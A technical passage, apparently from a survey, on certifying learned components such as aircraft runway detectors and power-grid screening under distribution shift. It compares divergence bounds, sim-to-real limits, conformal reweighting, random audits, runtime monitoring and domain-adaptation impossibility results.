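Kumar and colleagues object to the whole family of divergences that includes the Hellinger distance, because these divergences reach their maximum or become infinite when two distributions don't overlap. They argue that data from outside the test distribution, by definition, lie where the test data do not. This is right for changes that affect every image, such as a new lens.

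Many field distributions largely overlap with the test distribution. Suppose 1% of field images show fog and the test had none. The Hellinger distance is then 0.07, and a model with a test error of 5% has a field error of at most 10.2%, even if it gets every foggy image wrong. But under the colour distance of Kumar and colleagues, a clear image and a foggy one are infinitely far apart, because no change of colour balance turns the first into the second. Even 1% of such images makes the Wasserstein distance infinite, so the certificate gives no useful bound.

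The Hellinger distance is small when a few inputs change completely, and the Wasserstein distance is small when all inputs change slightly, so each suits a different kind of change. A buyer who expects both kinds of change would need a certificate for each distance, or a proof that combines them.

The Wasserstein distance is also difficult to use because someone has to define how far apart two images are. Pixel distance is as poor a choice here as it is for certified radii. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring colour changes directly, but they acknowledge that their predefined distances may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave weather to future work. The Hellinger distance doesn't need a distance between images, but for that reason it treats a slight tint and a completely black picture as equally new.

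Sampling also affects the choice of distance. Some methods centre the uncertainty set on the test sample and must make it large enough to contain P. Chu notes that the Wasserstein distance this requires shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N samples of n-dimensional data. Halving it takes 32 times as many samples for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 2³⁰⁷² times as many for a small colour image. With the Hellinger distance, this approach fails because any continuous distribution is at distance 1 from a finite sample. Weber et al. and Kumar et al. both avoid the problem by centring the set on P and using the sample only to estimate the model's performance there.

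### Why a smooth model is not enough

A common way to obtain a Wasserstein certificate is to bound how steeply the loss can rise. If moving an input by one unit never raises the loss by more than L, then moving inputs by an average of ε raises the average loss by at most L·ε. This Lipschitz certificate is simple but often loose, because L is set by the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the input space.

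Chu replaces the single slope with a curve. For each distance t, the method finds the largest increase in loss that moving a test input by t can cause, then draws the lowest concave curve that stays above all these increases. The curve's height at ε bounds the increase in average loss. This also works for discontinuous losses, which have no finite L. For deep networks, Chu computes a simpler upper bound layer by layer, which was tighter than the Lipschitz certificate in an experiment on real data.

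All of these methods need to account for the correct answers as well as the model's outputs. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and a model always answers 0. The model is perfectly smooth, since its output never changes. If every test input is −0.01 and every field input is +0.01, its error rises from 0 to 100%, even though the inputs have moved by only 0.02. This is a covariate shift, because the rule for the correct answer stays the same. A certificate based only on the model's smoothness would bound the increase in error at zero.

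The example does not depend on the field inputs being new. If 1% of the test inputs were already at +0.01, the test error would be 1% and the certificate would guarantee a field error of 1%, but the actual field error would still be 100%.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) appears to make this mistake. It states that, under covariate shift, the field error exceeds the test error by at most the Wasserstein distance times the smoothness of the model and loss. In the version dated 6 February 2026, the proof of Lemma 3.8 compares the expected loss at two inputs, x and x′, but uses the correct answers at x for both, so it ignores any difference between the correct answers at the two inputs. The paper also discusses a model that always answers 0, but its example changes the rule for the correct answer, and it concludes that the covariate shift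 assumption excludes that example. The variant with inputs at ±0.01 satisfies the paper's assumptions and contradicts the lemma.

One fix is to assume that the correct answers change gradually too. If the probability of any answer changes by at most K per unit of distance, adding K·ε to the limit is enough. But K is infinite near a sharp boundary. For example, with a runway detector, moving the threshold of the permitted approach by a metre can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

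Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the distance between two examples as infinite if their correct answers differ. This assumes that a shift can change inputs but not their correct answers. In the example, the shift from −0.01 to +0.01 is infinitely large and lies outside the guarantee. The assumption is reasonable for a change of colour balance, since a frog with a blue tint is still a frog. It is harder to justify when the field contains new scenes rather than altered versions of old ones. Weber and colleagues don't need the assumption, because their distance applies to inputs and answers together. In the example, their distance is 1, so their method correctly gives no guarantee.

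### Components that act over time

An automatic landing system makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the next image it receives. Developers test such components largely in simulators, so P comes from a simulator and Q from the real world. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two environments the reality gap, and the difference between a component's results in the two the performance gap. A guarantee based on simulation has to turn a limit on the reality gap into a limit on the performance gap.

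The standard tool is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for simulators. At each step the component receives a reward between 0 and R, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its value, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose the simulator's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R and its probabilities for the next state by at most ε_P in total variation. The expected total rewards in simulation and reality then differ by at most

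ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ·ε_P·R / (1 − γ)².

The second term contains a square because a wrong transition can occur at every step and spoil all later steps. With a discount of 0.99, correct rewards and a transition error of 1%, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 × R / 0.0001 = 99R, while the largest possible total is 100R. The lemma therefore guarantees only that a component with a perfect score in this simulator will achieve at least 1% of that score in reality.

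Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma exaggerates. It counts a new 1% of error at every step, even after most of the probability has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the simulated and real distributions over states. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least 0.99ᵗ remains. With correct rewards, the difference in total reward is then at most

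R·[1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P))],

which is about 49.7R in the example.

This limit cannot be reduced without more information. If a simulated vehicle always stays on course and earns the full reward, while the real vehicle has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the course permanently, the two totals differ by exactly 49.7R. The improvement disappears for small errors. Under either formula, guaranteeing that simulation and reality differ by at most 1% of the largest total requires a transition error of about one in 10,000.

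If the component receives images, the simulator's images have to be accurate too. Mahajan and Zhang add a term for errors in the component's observations. This term is larger when the component's decisions are more sensitive to those observations. Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of error, including lens distortion, worn parts, falling battery voltage, and friction that varies with speed. Few developers could show that these together change the next state by less than 1% in every situation.

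In practice, components often transfer far better than such limits suggest. Aljalbout and colleagues point to racing drones that learned in simulation and beat human champions. They argue that a simulator cannot copy reality exactly and does not need to, because a component can be insensitive to the simulator's errors. But they warn that training can lead a component to exploit those errors. The worst case is therefore more plausible for a component that developers optimised in the simulator than for one they only tested there.

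*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single worst-case error with a separate error limit for each combination of state and control input. These limits hold over the entire state space with a stated confidence. If a simulator is accurate in level flight but poor near the ground, the large error there need not weaken the guarantee everywhere. The method still depends on a limit on how fast the dynamics can change between sampled states.

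Another approach is to measure how much the results differ between simulation and reality, rather than how much the environments differ. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) compares methods that assume a size for this difference with methods that estimate it from paired trials. In a paired trial, a robot might move the same red box from the same starting position in simulation and in reality. If engineers assume too small a difference, the certificate is wrong, and if they assume a large one to be safe, its bounds become wide. With paired trials, the most useful simulator is the one with the most constant error, even if that error is large. For example, if engineers know that a simulator always overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points, they can subtract 10 points from its results.

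In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) give a guarantee that does not depend on the simulator or on an assumed distance between simulation and reality. They train new versions of a component in simulation but approve each one using records from a safe older version already operating in the real environment. A poor simulator affects only how many real records the approval test needs. However, the method requires a safe component in service before it can approve a new one.

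## Guarantees that draw on data from the field

A guarantee is stronger when it draws on field data, whether from paired trials or from records of an older version already in service. A stricter view is that nobody should issue a certificate without such data.

Suppose two airlines buy the same camera system. One takes 10% of its images at dusk and the other takes 40%, so the error rate is 0.29% for the first and 0.86% for the second. The test results are the same for both, so no calculation from them can tell the airlines apart. A certificate based on those results alone must either assume something about the field or allow for so many field distributions that its limit is of little use, like the 16.4% in the previous section. Operational profiles, operational design domains and uncertainty sets all have this problem, because the frequencies, the mix of conditions and the distance between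 P and Q can't be determined from the test.

More test images would only make the estimate for the wrong mix more precise. By contrast, on 2,000 labelled images from the second airline's own flights, the system would make about 17 errors, while one that just met a 0.5% target would make about 10.

The argument for using field data is strongest when a component's own decisions change the field. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) gives the example of a learned power-grid controller that runs the network differently from the operators who produced the historical data. The field distribution doesn't exist until the controller starts running, so no earlier sample can represent it.

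### Accepting or rejecting a field sample

Unlabelled field inputs are cheap to collect; an airline, for example, can record images on flights it already makes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, worked out what a learning algorithm can guarantee given these inputs and labelled data from P.

The algorithm either rejects the field sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ: if it accepts, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε, and if the inputs have the same distribution in P and Q, it accepts. Under this definition, the field inputs can have any distribution.

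This version applies when some model in the class gives the right answer for every input in both P and Q. Otherwise the guarantee must include the joint error λ, the smallest sum of test error and field error that any single model in the class can reach. The limit on the field error then becomes a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term proportional to λ.

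Suppose, for example, that P and Q contain the same images but airports have closed some runways, so the correct answer has changed for 10% of the images. Any single model gets those images wrong either in the test or in the field, so λ is at least 10%. The algorithm accepts the unlabelled field images because they look the same as the test images. Its guarantee still holds because it includes λ, but nobody can calculate λ without field labels.

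To decide whether to reject, Klivans and colleagues check only the properties of P and Q that matter for the chosen class of models, because the number of samples needed to test whether P and Q are the same can grow exponentially with the number of input values. Their general method compares moments, which are averages of products of input values, such as the average brightness of a pixel or the average product of two pixels. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs clearly between P and the field sample, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the predicted class.

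This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so moments determine its average. If the moments of P and Q agree, two polynomials that are close to each other on P are also close on Q. The method covers any function that fits tightly between two polynomials, one never above it and one never below it. The five inputs of ACAS Xu have 125 moments up to degree 4, whereas the 3,072 values of a small colour image have 3.7 trillion.

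Linear classifiers allow a more direct check. The labelled data determine the boundary between the classes to within a small uncertainty, and all the boundaries within that uncertainty classify most inputs the same way. The algorithm counts the field inputs that these boundaries classify differently and rejects if there are too many.

| Class of models | Assumed distribution of inputs in P | Running time for d input values and error ε |
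|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin | A family that includes the standard normal distribution | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All linear classifiers, if one of them is always right | Standard normal | d to a power proportional to log(1/ε) |
| All linear classifiers, otherwise | Standard normal, or uniform over values of ±1 | d to a power of roughly 1/ε² |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over values of ±1 | d to a power proportional to log(s/ε) |
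| Convex regions | Standard normal | At least exponential in d |

The last row shows how much harder the task can be than ordinary learning. Without distribution shift, learning a convex region to a fixed accuracy takes time exponential in roughly the square root of d. If we ignore constants, that is about a thousand steps for 100 inputs, compared with 10³⁰ steps when the algorithm must also certify its accuracy in the field.

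These results are hard to use for a real component. Images don't follow a normal distribution, and the algorithm returns its own classifier, so it can't certify a network that a developer has already trained. The definition also allows the algorithm to reject whenever the test and field input distributions differ at all, so it could reject every airline with slightly more coastal runways than the test data.

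*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to small neural networks that output a number. If the algorithm accepts, its root-mean-square error in the field is at most the sum of the best training error in the class, λ and ε. The training inputs no longer have to be normally distributed, but they must be bounded or unlikely to take extreme values. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs rise smoothly between two limits, if the inputs are bounded and rare inputs can't dominate the averages.

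For deeper networks with general activation functions, including ReLU, the algorithm's running time is exponential in roughly k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With 10 neurons, a depth of 3 and ε = 0.1, that is around 2¹³⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm fits a kind of polynomial rather than training a network, and this polynomial is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best network in the class. The theory shows that such a certificate is possible in principle, but it is far from applying to the image networks that aircraft would carry.

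### Reweighting test data to match the field

Conformal prediction turns a component's past errors into a range for its next prediction. Suppose a component estimates the distance to the runway. Engineers set aside 99 labelled images as a calibration set, sort the component's errors on them and take the 95th smallest, say 40 metres. If the next image comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is at most 40 metres with at least 95% probability. The engineers don't need to know anything about the network. For a classifier, the same method gives a set of possible classes instead of a range.

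The ranking argument fails if the next image comes from a different distribution. Suppose errors exceed 40 metres in 2% of daylight images and 32% of dusk images. The overall rate is the intended 5% when 10% of images are taken at dusk, but it rises to 14% when 40% are.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) credits the remedy to Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues (2019). The engineers weight each calibration error by the density ratio of its image, so in this example a dusk image has a weight of 4 and a daylight image a weight of 2/3. They then choose the range that covers 95% of the errors by weight. Under covariate shift, this restores the guarantee if they know the density ratio exactly. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, because a few images carry much of the weight. Here, 1,000 weighted calibration images are worth only about as much as 500 unweighted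 ones.

In practice engineers have to estimate the ratio, usually by training a second classifier to tell test inputs from unlabelled field inputs. Lou and Luo's certificate addresses this case. Their method randomly varies the weights of the calibration examples many times, finds the range that each variation would require, and picks one that is wide enough in, for example, 95% of them. If the target error rate is α, the actual field error rate is then, with a stated confidence, at most

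α + Δw · Δs + Δshift + η.

The last term, η, allows for the limited number of calibration examples. Δw is the average error in the estimated density ratios. Δs measures how much the error rate depends on the input, and equals half the largest difference in error rate between any two kinds of input. Δshift measures, in the same way, how much the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, and is zero under pure covariate shift.

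Suppose the engineers estimate that 30% of field images come from dusk when the true share is 40%. Δw is then 0.2. If error rates at dusk and in daylight differ by at most 30 percentage points, Δs is 0.15, and the product allows for 3 extra percentage points of error. For the 40-metre range, the engineers' estimate would be off by exactly that amount, since they would expect 11% of errors to be too large when the true figure is 14%. Wrong weights do no harm if the component is equally reliable on all inputs, because the two terms are multiplied.

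Engineers can estimate Δs from the test data, but they can't fully check Δw without the true ratio. A few very large weights are a warning sign, but weights that are wrongly close to equal give no such warning. Unlabelled field data contain no information about Δshift, and Lou and Luo conclude that "labeled audits are the only verdict on it". So although the certificate has the right form, an operator can't calculate its value from unlabelled data.

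In Lou and Luo's experiments, each method was meant to keep the error rate below 10% in at least 95% of trials. On simulated data with a shift towards noisier inputs, two methods that ignored the shift failed in 85% and 92% of trials. Standard weighting failed in 43%, because its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Lou and Luo's method failed in 5.0%, but its ranges were 22% wider than those from standard weighting. They also predicted household wealth from satellite images in countries that had supplied no training data. On this task, the methods that ignored the shift failed in 26% and 29% of trials, standard weighting in 19% and Lou and Luo's method in 1.6%. These satellite results include only trials in which the calibration and field data overlapped enough.

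Another of their simulations supports the case against basing certificates on test data alone. One of the methods that ignored the shift failed in only 6% of trials with 10 calibration examples, but in all of them with 250. The small sample required a wide safety allowance, which happened to cover the shift. As the sample grew, the allowance shrank but the error from the shift stayed the same.

### Auditing a random sample of decisions

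Labels from the field are expensive when a person has to provide them, but a computer can sometimes produce them on demand. Grid operators must make sure that losing any one line would not overload another. On a test network with 300 nodes, a full calculation takes about 12 milliseconds per outage, or roughly 3 seconds for all 268 outages that matter. Operators therefore use a quick linear estimate to decide which outages to skip.

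Manoharan rejects a natural way to make this safe, which is to choose a cutoff for the estimate from historical data so that at most, say, 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. When a controller pushes the network harder, the same estimate corresponds to a higher risk, so the cutoff no longer guarantees that limit. On two of three test networks, between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages would have caused overloads. Updating the cutoff from recent outcomes didn't solve the problem. In the stressed state of the largest network, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that would have caused one, so hardly any cutoff could separate them from the safe ones. Reweighting the historical data would require the density ratio, which is unknown here, and wouldn't correct for a change in how the estimate relates to risk.

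Manoharan's alternative is an audit of every decision the controller makes:

1. The computer picks outages at random, without regard to their estimates, and runs the full calculation on them.
2. It starts with the strictest cutoff. From the audited outages below the cutoff, it calculates an upper confidence limit for the share that cause overloads.
3. If the limit is within the budget of 15%, it tries the next cutoff. It stops at the first one that fails.
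4. It runs the full calculation on every outage above the last cutoff that passed and skips the rest.

With 90% confidence, at most 15% of the outages below the final cutoff cause overloads. The audit already checked some of these outages, so the limit for the unchecked ones is slightly higher, about 19% if the audit covered a fifth of the group. The guarantee depends on the selection being random and the full calculation being right. It holds regardless of how good the quick estimate or the controller is. If the estimate is useless, no cutoff passes and the computer runs the full calculation for every outage, which is slow but safe.

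The audit can be small. For a single cutoff, 15 audited outages without an overload are enough for a budget of 15%, and 45 are enough for 5%. In the version used in the experiments, the size of the audit also depends on its results, which raises the number for a 15% budget from 15 to 27.

The table compares methods on the largest network, which has 1,354 nodes, under shifted conditions.

| Method for skipping outages | Skipped outages that would cause overloads | Outages that get the full calculation |
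|---|---|---|
| Quick estimate alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Quick estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cutoff from historical data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Full calculation for the worst outages by quick estimate | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audit | 1.1% | 47% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the audit's share of full calculations on this network as 23%, but its summary of the savings is consistent with the higher figure. The fourth method also stayed within the budget, but an operator using it could not have known how many calculations were enough.

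Across thousands of simulated decisions on three networks, the audit exceeded the budget in at most 5.8% of cases, below the permitted 10%. It saves less computation when more of the possible outages are dangerous. A controller that minimised cost without regard to outages doubled the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%, and the audit then ran 84% of the full calculations. This controller used conventional optimisation, and the audit has not yet been tested with a learned one.

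A budget of 15% is generous. On the 300-node network, where the method skips about 200 outages, the guarantee would allow about 30 of them to cause overloads, although the measured rate was only 0.5%. Manoharan accepts that the method can't replace full checks where the rules require them for every outage.

An airline could audit its camera system in the same way by having people label randomly chosen images, but its targets are much stricter. Establishing a limit of 0.5% requires 600 images with no errors, and a system with a true error rate of 0.29% would achieve that less than one time in five. The audit would usually need a few thousand labelled images, which is feasible for an airline, but not for every flight.

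### Checks while the component is in use

A pre-release audit goes out of date if conditions keep changing, so the evidence has to be renewed during operation. Checks differ in what they can detect and how quickly.

| Check | What it can detect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | An input unlike the development data | As the input arrives |
| Comparison of recent inputs with test inputs | A changed mix of familiar inputs | After a sample of independent inputs |
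| Error limit from a few labels | A higher error rate, whatever the cause | Once labels arrive and new cases make up enough of the recent record |
| E-value certificate | That a risk has been below its limit | After dozens or hundreds of outcomes |
| Revision of the safety case | An assumption that no longer holds | At the next review |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs by whether they fall outside the operational design domain, the training data or what the model has learned. For a car built for European roads, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered. Checking each image against the declared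 domain catches only the Chinese sign, so a detector also has to identify inputs on which the model is unreliable.

A detector that checks each image can flag an unfamiliar one before anyone acts on the prediction, but it misses changes in how often familiar images occur. For example, a rise in dusk images from 10% to 40% can be detected only by examining a sample of images together. About 50 independent images would be enough, but images from one landing share the same light, so the sample must span about 50 landings. Neither check can detect that a runway closed overnight, because the runway looks the same as before.

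Finding such changes requires labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper limit for the current error rate. While the limit is below a threshold, the component keeps working. When the limit rises above the threshold, the component hands its decisions to a person or another fallback, and the system prepares to retrain it or restore an earlier version. Warning signs that can be detected without labels affect how many labels the system requests, but the labels determine whether the component keeps working.

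They tested it on tissue images from one hospital after another, with an error threshold of 20% and labels that arrived 50 time steps late. Monitoring with alarms alone detected a change after 22 steps, and the full system detected it after 20. With alarms alone, performance took 210 steps to recover and there were 46 safety violations. The full system recovered in 62 steps with no violations, at almost eight times the operating cost. Without the labelled error limit, the full system had 7 violations.

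Both detection times are shorter than the label delay, so the first alarm presumably comes from the unlabelled signs. The guarantee is slower to reflect a sudden change because it applies to the average error over a recent window, which shifts gradually. If the window holds 1,000 inputs and the error rate jumps from 5% to 40%, the average passes 20% after about 430 new inputs. The labels arrive later still, and an aircraft could have made many landings by then.

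Frequent checking also creates a statistical problem. An ordinary test with 95% confidence can pass an unsafe component 5% of the time, so an operator who repeats it every day will eventually get a pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) avoids this by using e-values. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets that a risk is low. The operator can check it at any time, because if the risk is not low, the chance that the e-value ever reaches the required level is limited in advance.

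In one example, the goal is to show that a robot comes closer to an obstacle than predicted in less than 10% of steps. The evidence is a number that starts at 1. Each step without such an error multiplies it by 1.05, and each error multiplies it by 0.55. If the true risk is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. Without errors, the evidence reaches 20 after 62 steps, and one error adds 12 more error-free steps to the total. More aggressive factors would need only 29 error-free steps, the same as a single ordinary test, but the first error would reduce the evidence to zero permanently.

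The certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some time in the past. In a simulation with daily share prices, Trakas and colleagues needed 725 days to certify that a loss of more than 2.3% had a probability below 5%, and the probability later rose above 5% again. To use a certificate now, an operator needs a limit on how fast the risk can grow, and the data don't provide one.

The slowest check covers the whole safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues say people must approve the safety case before deployment and then maintain it throughout the system's life. Under this approach, known as continuous assurance, if engineers learned that the share of dusk images had quadrupled, they would revise the argument that relied on the old share.

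*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), proposes giving each learned component a written contract that states the conditions it assumes, such as sensor quality, and the properties its output should have. Engineers keep numbered versions of the contract and revise it as evidence from operation accumulates. When a monitor detects a violation, it switches from the learned controller to a simpler verified one. The switch can happen immediately, but revisions to the contract have to wait for people. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's lifetime as an open problem.

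### Whether this is still certification before release

Authorities issue type certificates before an aircraft carries passengers so that the passengers aren't part of the test. An approval that depends on field data seems to give up this protection. If a landing system's first thousand landings are needed to show that it is safe, people have to be on board before its safety has been shown.

The usual reply is staged release, in which the component first runs where its errors can do no harm, for example alongside a pilot who lands the aircraft without seeing its output. An airline with 20 aircraft that each land six times a day can collect one image from each of 600 landings in five days. Once the evidence is good enough, the component takes on more responsibility or a wider range of conditions.

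Trakas and colleagues built a small version of this into their robot. The robot starts with a safety margin known to be large enough and reduces it as certificates accumulate. In a simulated maze, it cut the margin by about half and reached its goal in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4, without exceeding the permitted risk in any run. A common method that controls only the long-run average exceeded that risk at some point in 99.5% of runs. However, the limit was loose, allowing a 30% chance of breaking the safety condition at each step, and the robot was given in advance the maximum rate at which the disturbances could change.

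Staged release also has weaknesses. Each stage changes the field distribution again, so five days of landings in June provide little evidence about landings at dusk in December. A component that runs silently beside a pilot doesn't affect the situations it meets, but one that controls the aircraft might, so results from the silent trial may not hold once the component is in control. Trials are also subject to the limits on what testing can show about very rare failures.

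An authority can still approve the procedure before release, including how the operator will draw the sample, which error limit applies and what happens when the component exceeds it. Manoharan's guarantee suits such an approval because it holds for every field distribution and because the audit comes before the operator relies on the controller's decision. This approach also needs a safe alternative for when the audit fails. The grid operator can always run the full calculation, but a camera system needs a pilot who is ready to land without it.

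## How much can be known about field conditions before release

Every approach except live audits requires some fact about the field distribution Q at approval. An operational profile requires the frequency of each condition, an uncertainty set requires a limit on the distance between P and Q, and a certified radius requires a limit on how far an input can change. Much of the disagreement between supporters of these approaches is about which of these facts can be known in advance.

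### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

The best-known answer comes from research on domain adaptation, which studies how to use data from one distribution to make predictions on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every model h in a class H,

field error of h ≤ test error of h + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

The middle term, the discrepancy, measures the difference between P and Q by its effect on how often models in the class disagree with each other. It equals ½·d, the largest gap, over all pairs of models, between a pair's disagreement rate on test inputs and its rate on field inputs. If two runway detectors disagree on 3% of test images and 11% of field images, and no other pair shows a larger gap, the term is 8 percentage points. The last term is the joint error λ, which also appears in the guarantee of Klivans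 and colleagues.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model whose test and field errors have the smallest sum, λ. In the field, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the field is at most ½·d higher than in the test. Wherever they disagree in the test, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their test errors. The field error of h is therefore at most its test error plus ½·d plus λ.

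Engineers can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled images, because checking whether two models disagree does not require correct answers. They can estimate it by training a classifier to tell test images from field images. Total variation is a more general distance, but it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

The estimate still requires a lot of data and computation. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 23 percentage points even with 10 million unlabelled images from each distribution. Klivans and colleagues point out that all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. In practice, engineers train an ordinary classifier and hope that it finds most of the difference between the distributions.

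λ is a harder problem, because nobody can calculate it without correct answers from the field. A developer may have good reasons to believe that λ is small. If pilots recognise runways equally well in both sets of images, some rule works for both. But the class H has to contain that rule, and enlarging H to include it adds more pairs of models that can disagree, which tends to increase the discrepancy.

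Developers have tried to get around the bound by training networks whose internal representations of images look the same for test and field data, which reduces the measured discrepancy to almost nothing. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the discrepancy and the test error are both low but the field error is not. A runway detector could fail this way if half of the test images contain a runway but only one field image in ten does. Suppose the detector makes no mistakes in the test and the two sets of representations match perfectly. It then reports a runway in half of the field images too, so at least 40% of its field answers are false alarms.

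### Two fields with the same inputs and opposite answers

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that a better proof would not remove λ, using a construction that needs only the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

The test inputs are odd numbers, and the correct answer for each is "no". The field inputs are even numbers, and the correct answer for each is "no" in field A and "yes" in field B. Each model in the class answers "yes" to numbers below some threshold and "no" to numbers above it.

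Two such models disagree on the numbers between their thresholds. Any stretch of numbers contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so ½·d is at most 0.2%. The covariate shift assumption also holds in both fields, because no number has two correct answers. Yet the developer receives the same labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers in both cases. Whatever model the developer builds, its errors in fields A and B add up to 100%, so its error is at least 50% in one of them. In the bound, only λ differs between the two fields, at 0 in field A and 100% in field B.

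The same example limits what a certificate can guarantee. A model that always answers "no" makes no errors in testing, but a certificate valid for both fields must allow an error rate of 100%.

A companion theorem covers the opposite case, in which λ is small but P and Q look different. Suppose the field consists entirely of a kind of input that makes up 1% of the test. Whichever answers are correct for those inputs, some model can get them right with only a few points of test error. But the developer still can't tell which answers are correct if the field inputs fall between the tested ones, as even numbers fall between odd ones. Under both theorems, for any method and any number of samples, some set of correct answers gives the method a field error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

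Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also found that reweighting the test data can increase field error. In one example, the model with the lowest test error gets every field input wrong, and reweighting brings the field error down towards zero. In another, the inputs are the same but the field answers are reversed, and reweighting raises the field error from zero towards 100%. Both examples have the same discrepancy and a small λ.

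It is reasonable to assume that correct answers for real images, unlike those for odd and even numbers, rarely change between similar inputs. If a small change to an image of a runway turned it into an image without one, pilots couldn't land. But this assumption goes beyond covariate shift, which only requires that the same input keep the same answer. A field camera almost never records an exact copy of a test image, so covariate shift alone puts almost no constraint on the correct answers for field images.

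Stronger assumptions give more encouraging results. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the answer of the most similar labelled example. Under covariate shift and a limited density ratio, their expected field error is at most twice the lowest achievable error, plus terms that depend on how the correct answers vary and on the number of dimensions. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) shows that a task that is feasible without a shift remains feasible under one if the density ratio is finite, though it may need orders of magnitude more data.

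Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples required for domain adaptation grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those samples can be unlabelled field inputs, which is a good reason to collect them early.

### When no input is much likelier in the field

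For certification, a limit on the density ratio gives a simple guarantee. Suppose the correct answers stay the same and no input is more than B times as likely in the field as in the test. Let fail(x) be 1 if the component fails on input x and 0 otherwise. Then

field failure rate = Σ q(x)·fail(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)]·p(x)·fail(x) ≤ B·Σ p(x)·fail(x) = B × test failure rate.

By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a failure support a test failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If B is 5, the field failure rate is at most five times that, or 5 in 10,000. The developer can lower the field limit to 1 in 10,000 by running five times as many tests, 150,000, without a failure.

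Now suppose that 0.1% of field inputs are of a kind that the test never included. The component may fail on all of them, which would add 10 failures in 10,000 and raise the limit to 15 in 10,000. More tests drawn from P would not reduce the two thirds of the limit that comes from these inputs.

Unlabelled field images can help estimate how common an untested kind of input is, if someone can recognise it. If 3,000 randomly chosen field images contain none, the 3/n rule limits its share to 0.1%, and 30,000 such images limit it to 0.01%. This doesn't work for kinds of input that nobody knows to look for.

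B itself is difficult to justify for images. If each of 3,072 independent features is at most 1.01 times as likely to take a given value in the field, the ratio for a whole image can still reach 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 19 trillion. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how restrictive a fixed limit becomes as features accumulate. They compare treated and untreated groups in a study, but the mathematics also applies to test and field inputs. With B = 5 and uncorrelated features, their argument allows the field average of each feature to differ from the test average by about 0.9 standard deviations when there are five features, but only 0.04 when there are 3,072. (They also limit the ratio from below. These figures use only the upper limit, which is all the failure bound needs.)

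Pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the restriction is much weaker for overall brightness than for fine texture. But a new camera or a different simulator produces small, consistent differences in texture.

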